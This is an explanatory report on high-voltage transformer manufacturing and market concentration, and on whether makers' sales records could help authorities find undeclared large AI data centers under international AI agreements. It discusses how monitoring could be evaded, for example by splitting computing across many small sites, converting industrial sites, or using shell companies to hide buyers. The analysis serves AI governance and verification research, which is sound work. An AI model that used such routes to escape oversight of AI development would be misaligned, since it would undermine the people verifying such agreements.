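# High-voltage transformer manufacturing in India, Turkey, Korea and Mexico, and the monitoring of large AI data centers

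## Large power transformers and why AI data centers need them

A power transformer raises or lowers the voltage of alternating current. Grid operators install them beside power stations, at junctions of the transmission network, and in the substations that feed towns and factories. The biggest AI data centers draw around a gigawatt (GW), roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, and typically take it from the transmission grid through a few very large transformers. These can take years to deliver, so a manufacturer may learn where someone plans to use that much power long before the site is running.

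### Voltage and ratings

The main parts of a transformer are two coils of copper conductor, called windings, around a shared steel core. Alternating current in the first winding magnetizes the core in one direction and then the other, 50 or 60 cycles a second, and the changing field induces a voltage in the second winding. The ratio of the two voltages equals the ratio of the turns, so a second winding with a tenth as many turns delivers a tenth of the voltage. It also delivers about ten times the current, because a large transformer loses less than 1% of the power as heat.

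Grids transmit power at high voltage to reduce the energy lost as heat in the wires. The power on a line is proportional to voltage times current, while the heat loss grows with the square of the current. At ten times the voltage, a line can carry the same power with a tenth of the current, which cuts the loss in a given wire to a hundredth. To carry 1 GW, a standard three-phase line needs about 1,700 amperes in each phase at 345 kilovolts (kV). At 34.5 kV it would need about 17,000 amperes, far more than an ordinary overhead line can carry.

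In practice, doubling a transmission line's voltage can more than quadruple the power it carries. The natural loading of a long line rises with the square of its voltage, which would give four times the power. Michael McNamara runs Lancium, the developer that provides the land and power equipment for the Stargate AI campus in Abilene, Texas. He told Robb (2025), in *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*, that doubling the voltage gives six times the power. Heavier conductors on the higher-voltage lines probably account for the difference. In a filing with the Texas utility regulator, Lancium compared one 765 kV circuit with three double circuits at 345 kV, which is the same ratio of six to one.

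A transformer has a voltage rating and a capacity rating. The voltage rating, in kilovolts (kV), gives the two voltages that the transformer connects, such as 230/34.5 kV. The capacity rating, in megavolt-amperes (MVA), is the product of voltage and current that the transformer can carry without overheating. Manufacturers usually state a factory's yearly output in gigavolt-amperes (GVA), each equal to 1,000 MVA.

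An MVA is close to a megawatt (MW), but it also counts current that only moves energy back and forth between the grid and the fields inside the customer's equipment. Engineers call this back-and-forth flow reactive power, and its current heats the transformer's windings like any other current. Apparent power S (in MVA), real power P (in MW) and reactive power Q are related by S² = P² + Q². The ratio P/S is the power factor. At a power factor of 0.95, a 100 MW load needs about 105 MVA of transformer capacity.

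A transformer can have more than one MVA rating. Virginia Transformer's portfolio, *CURRENT* (2026), lists a 115/34.5 kV unit with a base rating of 50 MVA and a top rating of 83.3 MVA. The lower rating normally applies with natural cooling and the higher one with fans or pumps running. A rule with a size threshold therefore has to specify which rating counts.

### Size classes

Distribution transformers, the smallest class on the grid, are mass-produced units that hang from poles or stand in street cabinets and serve homes and shops. The Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers* reports that the U.S. Department of Energy counted 34 manufacturers in the American market in April 2024 and estimated shipments of 1.5 million units in 2021.

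Customs statistics use a much higher threshold. Subheading 8504.23 of the Harmonized System, the trade classification that nearly all countries use, covers liquid-filled transformers above 10 MVA. A large power transformer is usually defined as one rated at least 100 MVA. The Department of Energy uses this threshold, and its definition, reproduced in Windpower Engineering's *Large Power Transformers and the U.S. Electric Grid*, refers to the maximum rating, so a unit with a base rating of 60 MVA and a maximum of 100 MVA would count. Transformers are also classified by voltage, and the top class, extra-high voltage, begins at 345 kV. Fewer factories can build transformers in this class because the insulation and test equipment must withstand much higher voltages.

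Figures for one class of transformer are often applied to another. ReliaMag's *The Aging Transformer Fleet* traces one such case. In 2012 the Department of Energy put the average age of large power transformers in the United States at about 40 years. The figure covered only units of 100 MVA and up, but nearly everyone who cites it omits that limit. The department's 2014 update expressly excluded distribution transformers, for which the country still had domestic factories and backup supplies.

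A count of manufacturers can mislead in the same way. Knowing that 34 firms sell distribution transformers is almost no help in working out how many could deliver a 300 MVA unit for a 345 kV line. Customs totals also need care, because a 12 MVA unit for a paper mill and a 400 MVA unit for a gigawatt campus fall under the same subheading.

### From the transmission line to the halls

A 400 MW campus needs its own high-voltage substation with several 230 kV or 345 kV feeds, according to Power Magazine, and a 1 GW campus needs a larger one. The incoming lines pass through circuit breakers and meet at busbars, the heavy conductors that connect the substation's equipment. The main transformers then lower the voltage, in the simplest layout to about 34.5 kV in one step. Switchgear divides the power among cables to the buildings. Near each hall, smaller transformers of a few MVA lower the voltage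 again to the few hundred volts that cooling equipment and power supplies can use.

*Yes, Transformers Are a Problem*, by the economist Dana Golden, explains that the standard inside the rack has been 54 volts of direct current. The chip designer Nvidia is leading a move to 800 volts. Golden also describes solid-state transformers, which do much of the conversion with power semiconductors and could feed an 800-volt system directly from a medium-voltage supply. They would replace the small transformers beside the data halls. A campus on a 345 kV line would still have to step down to medium voltage first, and conventional transformers remain the usual choice for that step.

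Some sites step the voltage down twice. IREN's *Sweetwater* describes a 1,400 MW bulk substation that the data center company is building at the first of its two Sweetwater sites in Texas. It will step the voltage down from 345 to 138 kV, and primary substations will then step it down to 34.5 kV, so all power there passes through two sets of high-voltage transformers. Meta's campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, has a similar layout. Industrial Info Resources' *Louisiana Greenlights Massive Power Projects for Meta Data Center* describes a 500/230 kV substation, eight new 230 kV lines and six substations that the customer will own.

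The company that orders the transformers is often not the one that runs the chips. In Louisiana, the utility is building the main substation, which covers about 55 acres, and Meta is paying for all of it, according to Entergy Louisiana (2025). At Abilene, Lancium is responsible for the power equipment, Crusoe constructs the buildings, and Oracle and OpenAI equip them. In Virginia, the utility Dominion Energy applied to build a 230/34.5 kV substation and 2.5 miles of double-circuit line, chiefly for one unnamed data center customer, because the two nearest substations would have overloaded, according to the Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Order for Notice and Hearing* (2024).

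### How many transformers a 1 GW campus needs

Take a campus that draws 1,000 MW at its grid connection. Modern AI data centers spend roughly 5 to 15% on top of the computers' own consumption for cooling and losses, so about 900 MW of this reaches the computers. The estimate then has three steps:

- Load: at a power factor of 0.95, a common requirement for large customers, 1,000 MW ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1,053 MVA.
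- Units: with transformers of 300 MVA each, 1,053 ÷ 300 ≈ 3.5, so the site needs four.
- Spare: one more lets the site run at full load after a failure, which makes five units and 5 × 300 = 1,500 MVA, or 1.5 GVA.

If "1 GW" means the computers alone, the load rises to about 1,160 MVA and four units still carry it. The choice of 300 MVA is an assumption, though an unexotic one: Mortenson's *Highlander 500kV Solar Substation* describes a solar farm with three units of 295 MVA. (It is also a reminder that data centers compete with many other buyers for this class of machine.)

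Abilene provides a check on the count. Mortenson's *Abilene Data Center Development* describes a 1 GW, 345 kV substation with five main power transformers and an in-service spare. The contractor gives no MVA ratings and does not make clear whether the spare is one of the five. If it is, the other four must carry at least 263 MVA each. If it is a sixth, the five must carry at least 211 MVA each. Either way, the total including the spare is about 1.3 GVA. Makers' ratings tend to exceed the minimum needed, so 1.5 GVA looks reasonable for a site of this design, with 1.3 GVA as the minimum.

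Ratings are also published for a second site, the Edsall substation in Fairfax County, which Dominion proposed for a data center customer that asked for 176 MW. The order accompanying the Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Hearing Examiner's Ruling* (2024) lists four 230/34.5 kV transformers of 84 MVA each. The arithmetic above also gives four, with three to carry the 185 MVA load and one spare. The total of 336 MVA is 1.9 MVA per megawatt, compared with 1.5 in the gigawatt estimate, partly because one spare is a larger share of a small set. Dominion also sized the station for growth in the surrounding area, so the match may be partly coincidence.

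Edsall matters for another reason. Each of its transformers falls below 100 MVA, and so the site contains no large power transformer at all. Salas O'Brien's *Data Center Substation* describes a bigger example in Indiana, where twelve units of 56 MVA on a 138 kV supply make up 672 MVA for two data centers. A maker's paper, Hitachi Energy (2025), works through an intermediate case of 150 MVA at 345/34.5 kV. Applied to each of these ratings, the three-step calculation gives quite different shopping lists for the same gigawatt:

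| Rating of one unit | Example of the rating | Units for 1,053 MVA | With one spare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 MVA | Close to the Highlander units | 4 | 5 | 1.50 GVA |
| 150 MVA | Hitachi Energy, 345/34.5 kV | 8 | 9 | 1.35 GVA |
| 84 MVA | Edsall, 230/34.5 kV | 13 | 14 | 1.18 GVA |
| 56 MVA | Salas O'Brien, 138 kV supply | 19 | 20 | 1.12 GVA |

The lower rows make small units look somewhat better than they are, because an engineer probably wouldn't rely on a single spare for twenty transformers. A site supplied at 138 kV also still depends on larger transformers upstream, which step the grid voltage down from 345 or 500 kV. Those may serve a whole district, so an order for them doesn't necessarily point to the campus.

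Sites that step the voltage down in two stages need more transformer capacity. The second case in Hitachi Energy's paper is a 120 MVA transformer at 138/34.5 kV. A gigawatt campus that added ten of these downstream of its five bulk units would need 2.7 GVA in total. The figure of 1.5 GVA therefore applies to a design with a single step down in large units, and it also depends on whether the gigawatt refers to computing power or grid capacity. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) puts the power of the computers there at 824 MW, while the campus has a 1 GW substation and a 200 MW one. At 1.5 MVA per megawatt, 1.2 GW of grid capacity would mean 1.8 GVA of transformers, or about 2.2 GVA for each gigawatt of computing.

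The transformer capacity installed at a site can also differ from what a factory has recently sold to it. Mortenson enlarged the older Abilene substation in 2024 with a main transformer moved from a nearby substation. At the new substation, three of the five main transformers were temporary, which let the company energize the full gigawatt by March 10, 2026, before the permanent units arrived. Some campuses avoid much of this equipment. According to Cleanview, xAI's Colossus 2 in the Memphis area gets power from generators at a nearby plant over medium-voltage lines, so that power doesn't need to be stepped down from transmission voltage.

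### How makers build a unit

Manufacturers first design the transformer for the particular order. Workers then build the core from sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel, each a fraction of a millimeter thick. This steel magnetizes easily in one direction, so it wastes little energy each time the field reverses. Workers cut the sheets and stack them into upright legs joined at the top and bottom. Meanwhile, winders wrap paper-insulated copper around cylinders and set spacers between the layers to leave channels for oil. Workers still do much of this by hand for the largest units.

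A crane lowers the finished windings over the legs. Workers close the core, then connect the leads and the tap changer, a switch that adjusts the output voltage while the transformer runs. The paper insulation has absorbed water from the air, which would weaken it electrically and shorten its life, so the assembly dries for days in a heated vacuum chamber. Workers then put it in a steel tank and fill the tank with oil under vacuum. The oil insulates the windings and carries away their heat.

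Finally, engineers test the transformer. They measure its voltage ratio and losses, run it until its temperature settles, and apply simulated lightning surges, which reach about a million volts for a 345 kV winding. They also check for partial discharges, small sparks inside the insulation that are an early sign of breakdown. If the transformer fails a test, the factory may have to open the tank and rebuild a winding. Because of these tests, a factory without a high-voltage test hall cannot properly enter the top class, however skilled its winders are.

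Crews usually drain the oil and remove the radiators and the bushings (the insulated terminals on top) before transport, but what remains is still enormous. ESB Networks' *Major transformer delivery marks milestone for electricity capacity* describes two units for an Irish substation that traveled from port in 555-tonne convoys over two weekends.

Makers build most large power transformers to order. Golden contrasts this with mass production, noting that specialists at a limited number of factories do the winding, drying and insulation. The buyer's grid determines much of the design, including the two voltages, the range of the tap changer and the impedance, which limits the current in a short circuit and has to match if several units are to share a load. The route to the site may limit the weight. The fluid also varies, with ester in Hitachi Energy's 120 MVA case and mineral oil in the 150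 MVA one. A unit made for one substation may therefore suit another poorly, and few makers would build large ones for stock.

Large transformers have long waits because they are custom-built and manufacturers' order books are full. Manufacturing Dive reported in 2025 that they could take up to three years from order to delivery. Over that time, the manufacturer accumulates a contract, drawings, test reports and a delivery plan, all for one customer and usually for one substation.

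Few factories can build large power transformers, and they build each one to a particular customer's order. If an authority could trace those customers to the sites they serve, it might find a large undeclared AI data center from the manufacturers' sales records.

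## How concentrated transformer manufacturing is

Concentration is the degree to which a few sellers account for most of a market. It affects how many companies an authority would have to ask for transformer sales records. Three agreements might be enough if three companies built nearly everything, but if sixty did, the authority would need a law that reached all of them, or a good guess about which ones a secretive buyer would choose. Measured concentration in transformer manufacturing is high or low depending on whether one counts owners, plants or countries, and on which sizes and buyers one includes.

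### Measuring concentration

The top-firm share is the combined market share of the largest few firms, usually three to five. It is easy to read and close to what an authority cares about, because it shows how much of the market a handful of agreements could cover. But it doesn't show how that share is divided among the firms. The top-three share is 90% both when three firms have 30% each and when one has 88% and the next two have 1% each.

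The Herfindahl-Hirschman index corrects for this. It is the sum of the squared market shares of all n firms, in percent:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring the shares gives large firms disproportionate weight, so one firm with 30% adds 900 points, while ten firms with 3% each add only 90 in total. US antitrust agencies classify a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated in their 2023 merger guidelines. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which for 1,800 is between five and six.

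Suppose five owners have one plant each and 20% of the market each. The index is 5 × 20² = 2,000. If each opens a second plant abroad and their shares don't change, the index stays at 2,000 even though the number of plants has doubled. If six independent makers instead enter with 5% each and the original five fall to 14% each, the index drops to 5 × 14² + 6 × 5² = 980 + 150 = 1,130. An acquisition that combines firms with shares a and b raises the index by 2ab, because (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab. The table shows the effect of these events one after another.

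| Event | Plants | Owners | Share of the original five | Index | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: five owners with 20% each | 5 | 5 | 100% | 2,000 | 5.0 |
| Each opens a plant abroad | 10 | 5 | 100% | 2,000 | 5.0 |
| Six independent makers take 5% each | 16 | 11 | 70% | 1,130 | 8.8 |
| One of the five buys two of the six | 16 | 9 | 80% | 1,460 | 6.8 |

If only the original five report their sales, and every plant can build what the buyer needs, the fourth column also shows the reporting regime's coverage. The index is a less reliable guide to coverage because it would fall if one reporting company split into two that both reported, even though the authority would still see the same sales.

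### New plants and new makers

A new independent transformer maker adds to the number of companies an authority has to deal with, while a new plant owned by an existing maker only adds capacity. No existing maker has records of the new company's sales. News reports on the transformer shortage tend not to distinguish between new makers and new plants.

Ownership of transformer manufacturing can be much more concentrated than the factories themselves, as Hitachi Energy shows. The company delivers more than 1,000 power transformers a year from 13 factories that share design platforms, according to its presentation *Powering the Future* (Patel, 2026). A single agreement with the group could in principle cover all 13, subject to the laws of the countries they are in. The company is now doubling its US output of small and medium-sized units at a plant in Mississippi, which adds capacity but no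 new owner. The plant will build units of 10 to 160 MVA for voltages up to 230 kV, according to *Hitachi to double US production of small and medium-sized power transformers* (Walton, 2026). Some of these will count as large power transformers, but none will be extra-high voltage.

Independent makers expand in the same way. HD Hyundai, a Korean group that already sold transformers in the United States, opened a $108 million factory in Montgomery, Alabama, in 2011. The factory gave American buyers a second place to buy from the same company.

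Plants also change owners, which a count of factories would not show. The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Large Power Transformers from South Korea* (2024), a review of import duties, lists several recent cases. Mitsubishi sold its factory in Memphis, Tennessee, to the Korean maker Hyosung in February 2020, so records of the plant's later sales belong to a Korean company instead of a Japanese one. Hyosung began operations there the next month. In 2021 Prolec-GE Waukesha bought SPX Transformer Solutions, and the contractor Quanta Services bought Pennsylvania Transformer.

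An experienced maker can also be new to a market. Buyers of large transformers normally ask for quotes only from suppliers they have already approved. According to the commission, they visit a factory, audit its quality controls and check its certificates before letting it bid. Large utilities then often sign agreements of two to five years with the suppliers they prefer. RMI's *Solving the Gridlock* notes that such preferences make it hard for new manufacturers to get certified. A Turkish or Indian company may therefore have built large units for decades and still not be a capable maker for an American utility. It becomes one when the utility approves it, even if no new factory is built.

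### World capacity

Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing* reports that the consultancy Rystad Energy put global capacity for making power transformers at 4,700 GVA in 2025, in about 400 plants owned by more than 260 companies. The average company would have about 1.5 plants and 18 GVA of capacity. If there were 260 companies of equal size, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration would be 38.

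The companies differ in size, so counting them can't rule out that a few dominate. Worldwide shares by owner are hard to find. MarketsandMarkets' *Top Power Transformer Companies* says the top global makers together have about 30–40% of the market, and names Hitachi Energy as the leader, with General Electric and Siemens also prominent. This is a loose commercial estimate and deserves little weight by itself. But even if three companies split the 40% equally, they would add just 530 points to the index.

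Hitachi Energy's output also suggests low concentration. The company calls itself the world's largest power transformer manufacturer, but if its 1,000 units averaged 200 MVA, which is probably an overestimate, they would come to 200 GVA, or about 4% of Rystad's total. The comparison is rough because output is not the same as capacity. Power transformer manufacturing as a whole is therefore not concentrated by any usual standard, and three agreements with the incumbents would leave most of it out.

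Most of that capacity, however, would be no use to someone building a gigawatt campus in Texas, because many of the plants build only smaller units and many sell mainly at home. Market share in the world total is therefore a poor guide to who could supply a given site. Trade figures and prices give a rough idea of how much capacity is open to foreign buyers. World trade in transformers above 10 MVA was worth $13.5 billion in 2023, according to the International Energy Agency's *Building the Future Transmission Grid*. Recent European orders for units of 50–100 MVA have cost $30,000–35,000 per MVA. At those prices, $13.5 billion would buy roughly 390 to 450 GVA, less than a tenth of the world's capacity. The average traded unit may well have been cheaper, since prices have risen and Chinese makers charge less, but even at half the price the traded volume would be under a fifth of capacity.

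### Exporting countries

China, Korea, Turkey and Italy accounted for half of that trade in 2023, and China alone for a quarter. The combined value of their exports rose by 80% between 2018 and 2023. The main suppliers vary considerably by region. Latin America buys nearly two-thirds of its imported power transformers from China. The IEA lists China, Germany, India and Turkey as the main suppliers to Africa, and Mexico, Europe and Korea as the main suppliers to the United States.

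One can calculate an index for exporting countries too. China's quarter of exports adds 625 points, and the quarter shared by the other three countries adds at least 208, the figure if they split it evenly. The total is more than 830 before counting any other country, so exports are considerably more concentrated by country than world capacity appears to be by company. This would matter for a regime that worked through governments, since agreements with four of them would cover half of exports.

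Concentration by country matters less for a monitoring regime that works through companies, because a country's exports can come from one owner or from dozens. The trade commission found that four producers accounted for virtually all of the large transformers that the United States imported from Korea in 2023. When the commission upheld the Korean duties in an earlier review, Panjiva's *GE and Siemens Mexican Operations Saved By Retained American Tariffs* put Mexico's share of American imports at 39% and Korea's at 23%. Mexico's exporters had different owners, including GE, whose subsidiaries exported $168 million in twelve months, and Siemens. A shift of orders from Korea to Mexico could therefore move sales from independent makers to incumbents, but customs data would show only the change in each country's share.

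### American and European imports

The United States makes only a small part of the large transformers it uses. RMI says domestic production met 20% of demand for large power transformers in 2025 and about 50% for distribution transformers. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that imports would make up 80% of US power transformer supply that year and 50% of distribution transformer supply. These figures match so closely that they probably come from the same estimate and aren't independent evidence.

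The trade commission has firmer numbers for an earlier period, based on questionnaires that makers and importers filled in. They cover units with a top rating of 60 MVA or more:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American consumption (GVA) | 148.3 | 177.6 | 175.8 |
| Capacity of American plants (GVA) | 58.9 | 61.8 | 66.2 |
| Use of that capacity | 84.5% | 78.0% | 77.7% |
| Share of consumption made in the United States | 32.5% | 30.0% | 29.2% |

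American plants increased their capacity by 12% over the period but still lost share, because demand grew faster and they ran further below capacity. Producers told the commission about limited capacity and supply chain disruptions. The figures of 29% for 2023 and 20% for 2025 come from sources that use different definitions, so they are not evidence of a fall. Imports clearly dominate under either definition.

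"Made in the United States" also refers to where a transformer is made, not who owns the plant. The commission lists eight current producers with ten plants. Two of the producers are Korean-owned, one belongs to the Brazilian group WEG, and one is Hitachi Energy. The only other producer with ties to an incumbent was Prolec-GE Waukesha, part of a joint venture with GE. Independent makers owned most of the listed producers, although the public version omits how much each produced.

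According to Rystad, Mexico, China, Korea and Europe together supplied 76% of American imports of 10–100 MVA transformers in 2025 and 70% of imports at 100 MVA and above. Brazil is a growing supplier. A slightly larger share of the bigger units came from outside the four main origins, although one would expect fewer countries to be able to make them. Rystad counts Europe as a single origin, which makes imports look more concentrated than a country-by-country count would.

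Mexico supplied 34% of American transformer imports by value from July 2025 to July 2026, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *Grid Supply Chain Security* (2026). This includes distribution transformers and the small dry-type units in buildings, and no separate figure is available for Mexico's share of large transformers. The trade commission named Mexico first among the non-Korean sources of 60 MVA units in 2023, followed by the Netherlands, Brazil, Croatia, China, Poland and Canada.

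Europe used to be a net exporter of power transformers and is becoming a net importer. Since 2015, its imports from Turkey have grown nearly eightfold and those from Korea have about doubled. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* (2026) reports that non-European suppliers account for 42% of Europe's imports. The rest is trade among European countries. These figures leave out transformers that Europeans buy from factories in their own country, so the non-European share of everything installed in Europe must be lower than 42%.

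### Transformers of 100 MVA and above

Usable market share data for large power transformers covers one company in one region. HD Hyundai Electric had 25.7% of the North American market for units of 100 MVA and above in 2025, according to a report by the research firm Goulden Reports cited in Transformers Magazine. It ranked first for the second year in a row.

HD Hyundai's share alone sets limits on the index. It contributes 25.7² ≈ 660 points, so the index cannot be lower than that. No other company can exceed 25.7%, so the index would be highest if three companies had 25.7% each and a fourth had the remaining 22.9%, which gives 3 × 660 + 524 ≈ 2,500. The index is therefore between 660 and 2,500. This range is too wide to settle whether the market is highly concentrated, because it includes the threshold of 1,800.

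The largest supplier of this class in North America is an independent maker, and the three incumbents together can have had at most 74.3% of the market. Their actual share was surely well below that, because Hyosung, WEG, Virginia Transformer and several importers also sell there. A reporting regime limited to the three incumbents would have missed at least a quarter of the large transformers sold in North America in 2025.

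Data center developers have also had a wider choice of suppliers than utilities. American utilities have largely avoided Chinese transformers since the first federal restriction in 2020. Data centers have bought them to shorten their waits, especially at 100 MVA and above, where the shortage is worst, according to Wood Mackenzie's *US executive order banning Chinese bulk-power equipment*. In Latitude Media's *Three questions left open by Trump's bulk power executive order*, Wood Mackenzie analyst Ben Boucher said that American imports of large Chinese transformers had quadrupled since 2023, in step with data center demand. These imports started from a low base, and the 2026 order may reduce them. Still, market shares that combine utilities and data centers will overstate how concentrated the developers' options are.

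No comparable worldwide figures for each company's share seem to be public for transformers of 100 MVA and above. Rystad counts 260 companies in total but does not say how many of them build transformers this large.

### Extra-high voltage

Manufacturing is probably most concentrated at 345 kV and above, where insulation and testing are more demanding. Dust particles can also ruin an 800 kV transformer, according to the trade commission, so makers keep their winding and assembly areas almost as clean as a laboratory. The number of American suppliers falls as the class gets more demanding, from 34 for distribution transformers to eight for units of 60 MVA and up, and apparently one for 765 kV, the highest voltage on the American grid.

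Hyosung's plant in Memphis is the only site in the United States able to design and build 765 kV transformers, and the company has supplied nearly half of those installed on the American grid, according to Financial News (2026). The Korea JoongAng Daily gives the same share, but both accounts appear to come from Hyosung, so the second adds little support to the first. If the share is right, Hyosung alone contributes about 2,400 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and the 765 kV segment is highly concentrated whatever the other makers' shares are.

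The figure, however, describes transformers installed over many years, and recent orders look more mixed. In 2026, HD Hyundai Electric won a $119 million contract for 765 kV transformers and reactors (coils that control voltage on long lines) for a project in the south-central United States (Transformer Technology, *HD Hyundai Electric Expands US Grid Presence with $119 Million Contract*, 2026). The Chinese maker JSHP has reportedly delivered 765 kV units to American customers in about a year, while some European and American factories quoted three to six years. Because buyers can import, the only domestic plant does not have a monopoly. The leading companies here are also independent makers, so high concentration would help an authority only if Korean companies agreed to report.

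765 kV is also a tiny part of the extra-high-voltage class. The commission counts 2,588 American transmission lines at 345 kV, 810 at 500 kV and 46 at 735 kV or more. The AI campuses at Abilene, Sweetwater and Richland Parish all depend on the lower two levels. Transformer market shares by owner at these voltages do not appear to be public, either for the United States or for the world. The IEA warns that supply of certain grid components is concentrated among a few top-tier suppliers, but it publishes no company shares for transformers.

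Official statistics don't fill this gap. In the original American duty case, Hyundai and Hyosung asked the trade commission to treat the most demanding transformers as a separate product. Their proposed top category covered units of at least 60 MVA for lines of 500 kV and above, and units of more than 300 MVA for 345 kV lines. At 345 kV, the 300 MVA units in the earlier estimate for a gigawatt campus would have fallen just below the threshold. The commission rejected the split and kept all units of 60 MVA and up as one product. It also deletes individual companies' shares from its public reports because they are confidential business information.

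The commission itself has seen those shares. For its 2024 review, it used questionnaires from ten American producers, twelve importers and four Korean manufacturers. The producers accounted for the vast majority of American output, and the importers for virtually all shipments from Korea and a large majority of those from elsewhere. Some of these firms belong to the same corporate groups. Fewer than thirty companies could therefore account for most American purchases of transformers of 60 MVA and above, and the commission had already obtained their figures.

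## What transformer makers' sales records could reveal

The U.S. International Trade Commission collected sales figures from fewer than thirty companies to review import duties. An authority looking for undeclared AI data centers would want similar records that also include the delivery site. It could get them through a reporting regime, meaning any rule or agreement under which makers report what they sell, to whom and for which site.

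### Monitoring value

The monitoring value of such a regime is how much the makers' reports raise the chance of learning of a large undeclared AI site. Suppose that other methods, such as satellite images, would find the site with probability d, and that the reports would find it with probability r, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one succeeds is d + (1 − d)r, so the monitoring value is

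V = (1 − d)r

If r is 0.7, the reports add 49 percentage points when d is 0.3, but only 7 points when d is 0.9.

For large sites that nobody hides, d is already high. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements, concludes that satellites reliably pick out data centers above about 10 MW, mainly by their cooling equipment. One image classifier it cites recognized every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A gigawatt campus is a hundred times larger than that threshold. For such sites, transformer records would add little except earlier warning. Satellites show nothing until work on the ground begins, but buyers can wait up to four years for a large transformer, according to RMI, so they may order it before then.

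The records could add more on location. Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it traced 15.7 million of them (78%) to the companies that own them, but that the facilities it has identified hold only 15%. Epoch looked only for large facilities, so a broader search would surely find more. Still, chip sales tend to show who has the chips but not where they run. A large transformer stays at the site that uses the power, and moving it takes a heavy-haul convoy.

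The case for collecting transformer sales records has four premises:

1. A large AI site needs large transformers.
2. Few makers can supply them.
3. The maker knows who is buying and where the unit will go.
4. The makers would report what they know.

The argument for monitoring transformer sales is a special case of a more general one. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) recommends focusing monitoring on computing hardware, because frontier AI requires it and its physical bulk makes it easier to detect than data or algorithms. Because transformers are a step further from AI than chips are, both premises are weaker for them.

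### Large sites and large transformers

A gigawatt campus that steps power down once from the transmission grid needs about 1.5 GVA of transformers. Some sites generate their own power at medium voltage or use many units below 100 MVA, so the first premise has exceptions even among sites that nobody is trying to hide.

A developer could also spread the computing over many sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a training run on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, split among 20 data centers with 5,000 chips each. Each data center would draw about 6 MW, which at a power factor of 0.95 requires 6.3 MVA of transformer capacity, too little even for the customs class that starts at 10 MVA. They suppose the split might cost 30% more than a single site, which a government could afford, though the figure is only illustrative.

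This objection is weaker for a gigawatt. A developer would need about 170 sites of 6 MW each, all with their own grid connections, and crews to look after them. But Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement in chip performance per watt of about 1.6 times a year. If that continued for five years, the computing that takes a gigawatt today would need about 95 MW, which one 150 MVA transformer could carry. The first premise is therefore fairly safe for sites that draw a great deal of power, but it gets steadily less safe for sites that do a fixed amount of computing.

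A data center in a converted industrial site may need no new transformers. An aluminum smelter, for example, already has a large grid connection, so its conversion might not appear in any maker's recent sales records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, suggests that inspectors might visit every smelter to make sure that none has become a secret data center.

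### The number of suppliers

Few companies can supply AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 fabrication plants that an authority would need to monitor. By contrast, about 260 companies make power transformers, and certainly more than three of them can build the ones a gigawatt campus needs.

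Whether only a few makers are capable also depends on the buyer. A maker counts as capable if the buyer will accept it and it can build, test and deliver a transformer with the rating and voltage the site needs. Data center developers accept more makers than utilities do.

The nearest parallel in the literature is the underwater data center. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) found that such a site would be hard to detect once it was running and easier to detect during construction. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, the closest existing skill to making the pressure vessels. About 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the power cables that a large site needs. However, the paper warns that if many yards started to produce the pressure vessels in series, they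 would erode "the monitoring advantage of supply-chain concentration". New transformer makers could have the same effect. Transformers are harder to monitor in one respect. Observers can follow the cable ships by their transponders and watch the yards by satellite, but satellite images of a transformer factory don't show who its customers are.

The current shortage gives buyers a strong reason to look beyond their usual suppliers. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100 MW data center in the United States more than $500 million over its life. At 1.5 MVA per megawatt and recent European prices of $30,000–35,000 per MVA, the transformers for that site would cost about $5 million. The delay would cost roughly a hundred times as much as the equipment, so a developer would sensibly pay double for a unit that arrives a few months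 earlier. Most buyers probably choose a maker by its delivery date, without considering what it reports.

### What a maker knows about the site

A maker that designs a transformer for one substation has to know the voltages there and usually has to plan the delivery. Shipping records can also include the end user's name. Oligarch Watch's *Musk's AI supercomputer, used by U.S. military, secretly relies on Chinese hardware* used bills of lading to trace 2,218 metric tons of Chinese-made transformers to xAI, some rated above 10 MVA. The shipments came to 1,069 packages averaging about two tons each, so most must have held small units or parts. Even so, a journalist with a commercial customs database could connect the equipment to an AI company.

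However, the maker's records may list only a utility or a developer as the customer, as at Meta's Louisiana campus and at Abilene. If the transformer is sold under a multi-year supply agreement, the maker may know which substation it is for but nothing about the load that substation serves.

Where the utility has to answer, a second inquiry could often close this gap, because a utility knows who its gigawatt customers are. There is also a precedent for tracing equipment to its final user. The U.S. State Department's Blue Lantern program, described in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), checks exports of defense equipment before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. An authority could check a sample of large transformers in the same way instead of relying on the name in the contract. Wasil and colleagues point out that shell companies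 can defeat monitoring of payments, and such companies could also hide the real buyer on a transformer order.

Even if the authority had the right buyer and address, it would know only that someone there plans to use a lot of power, because the transformer for an AI campus can be identical to one for a solar farm or a steelworks. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, with an estimated total of 10,275 MW and up to 500 MW at a single site. Someone would have to rule out such sites one by one. Satellite images and permits would settle most cases with little effort, but the doubtful ones could need an inspection. Inspections may be scarce, since the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, and each needs the consensus of the treaty's executive council.

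### Whether makers would report

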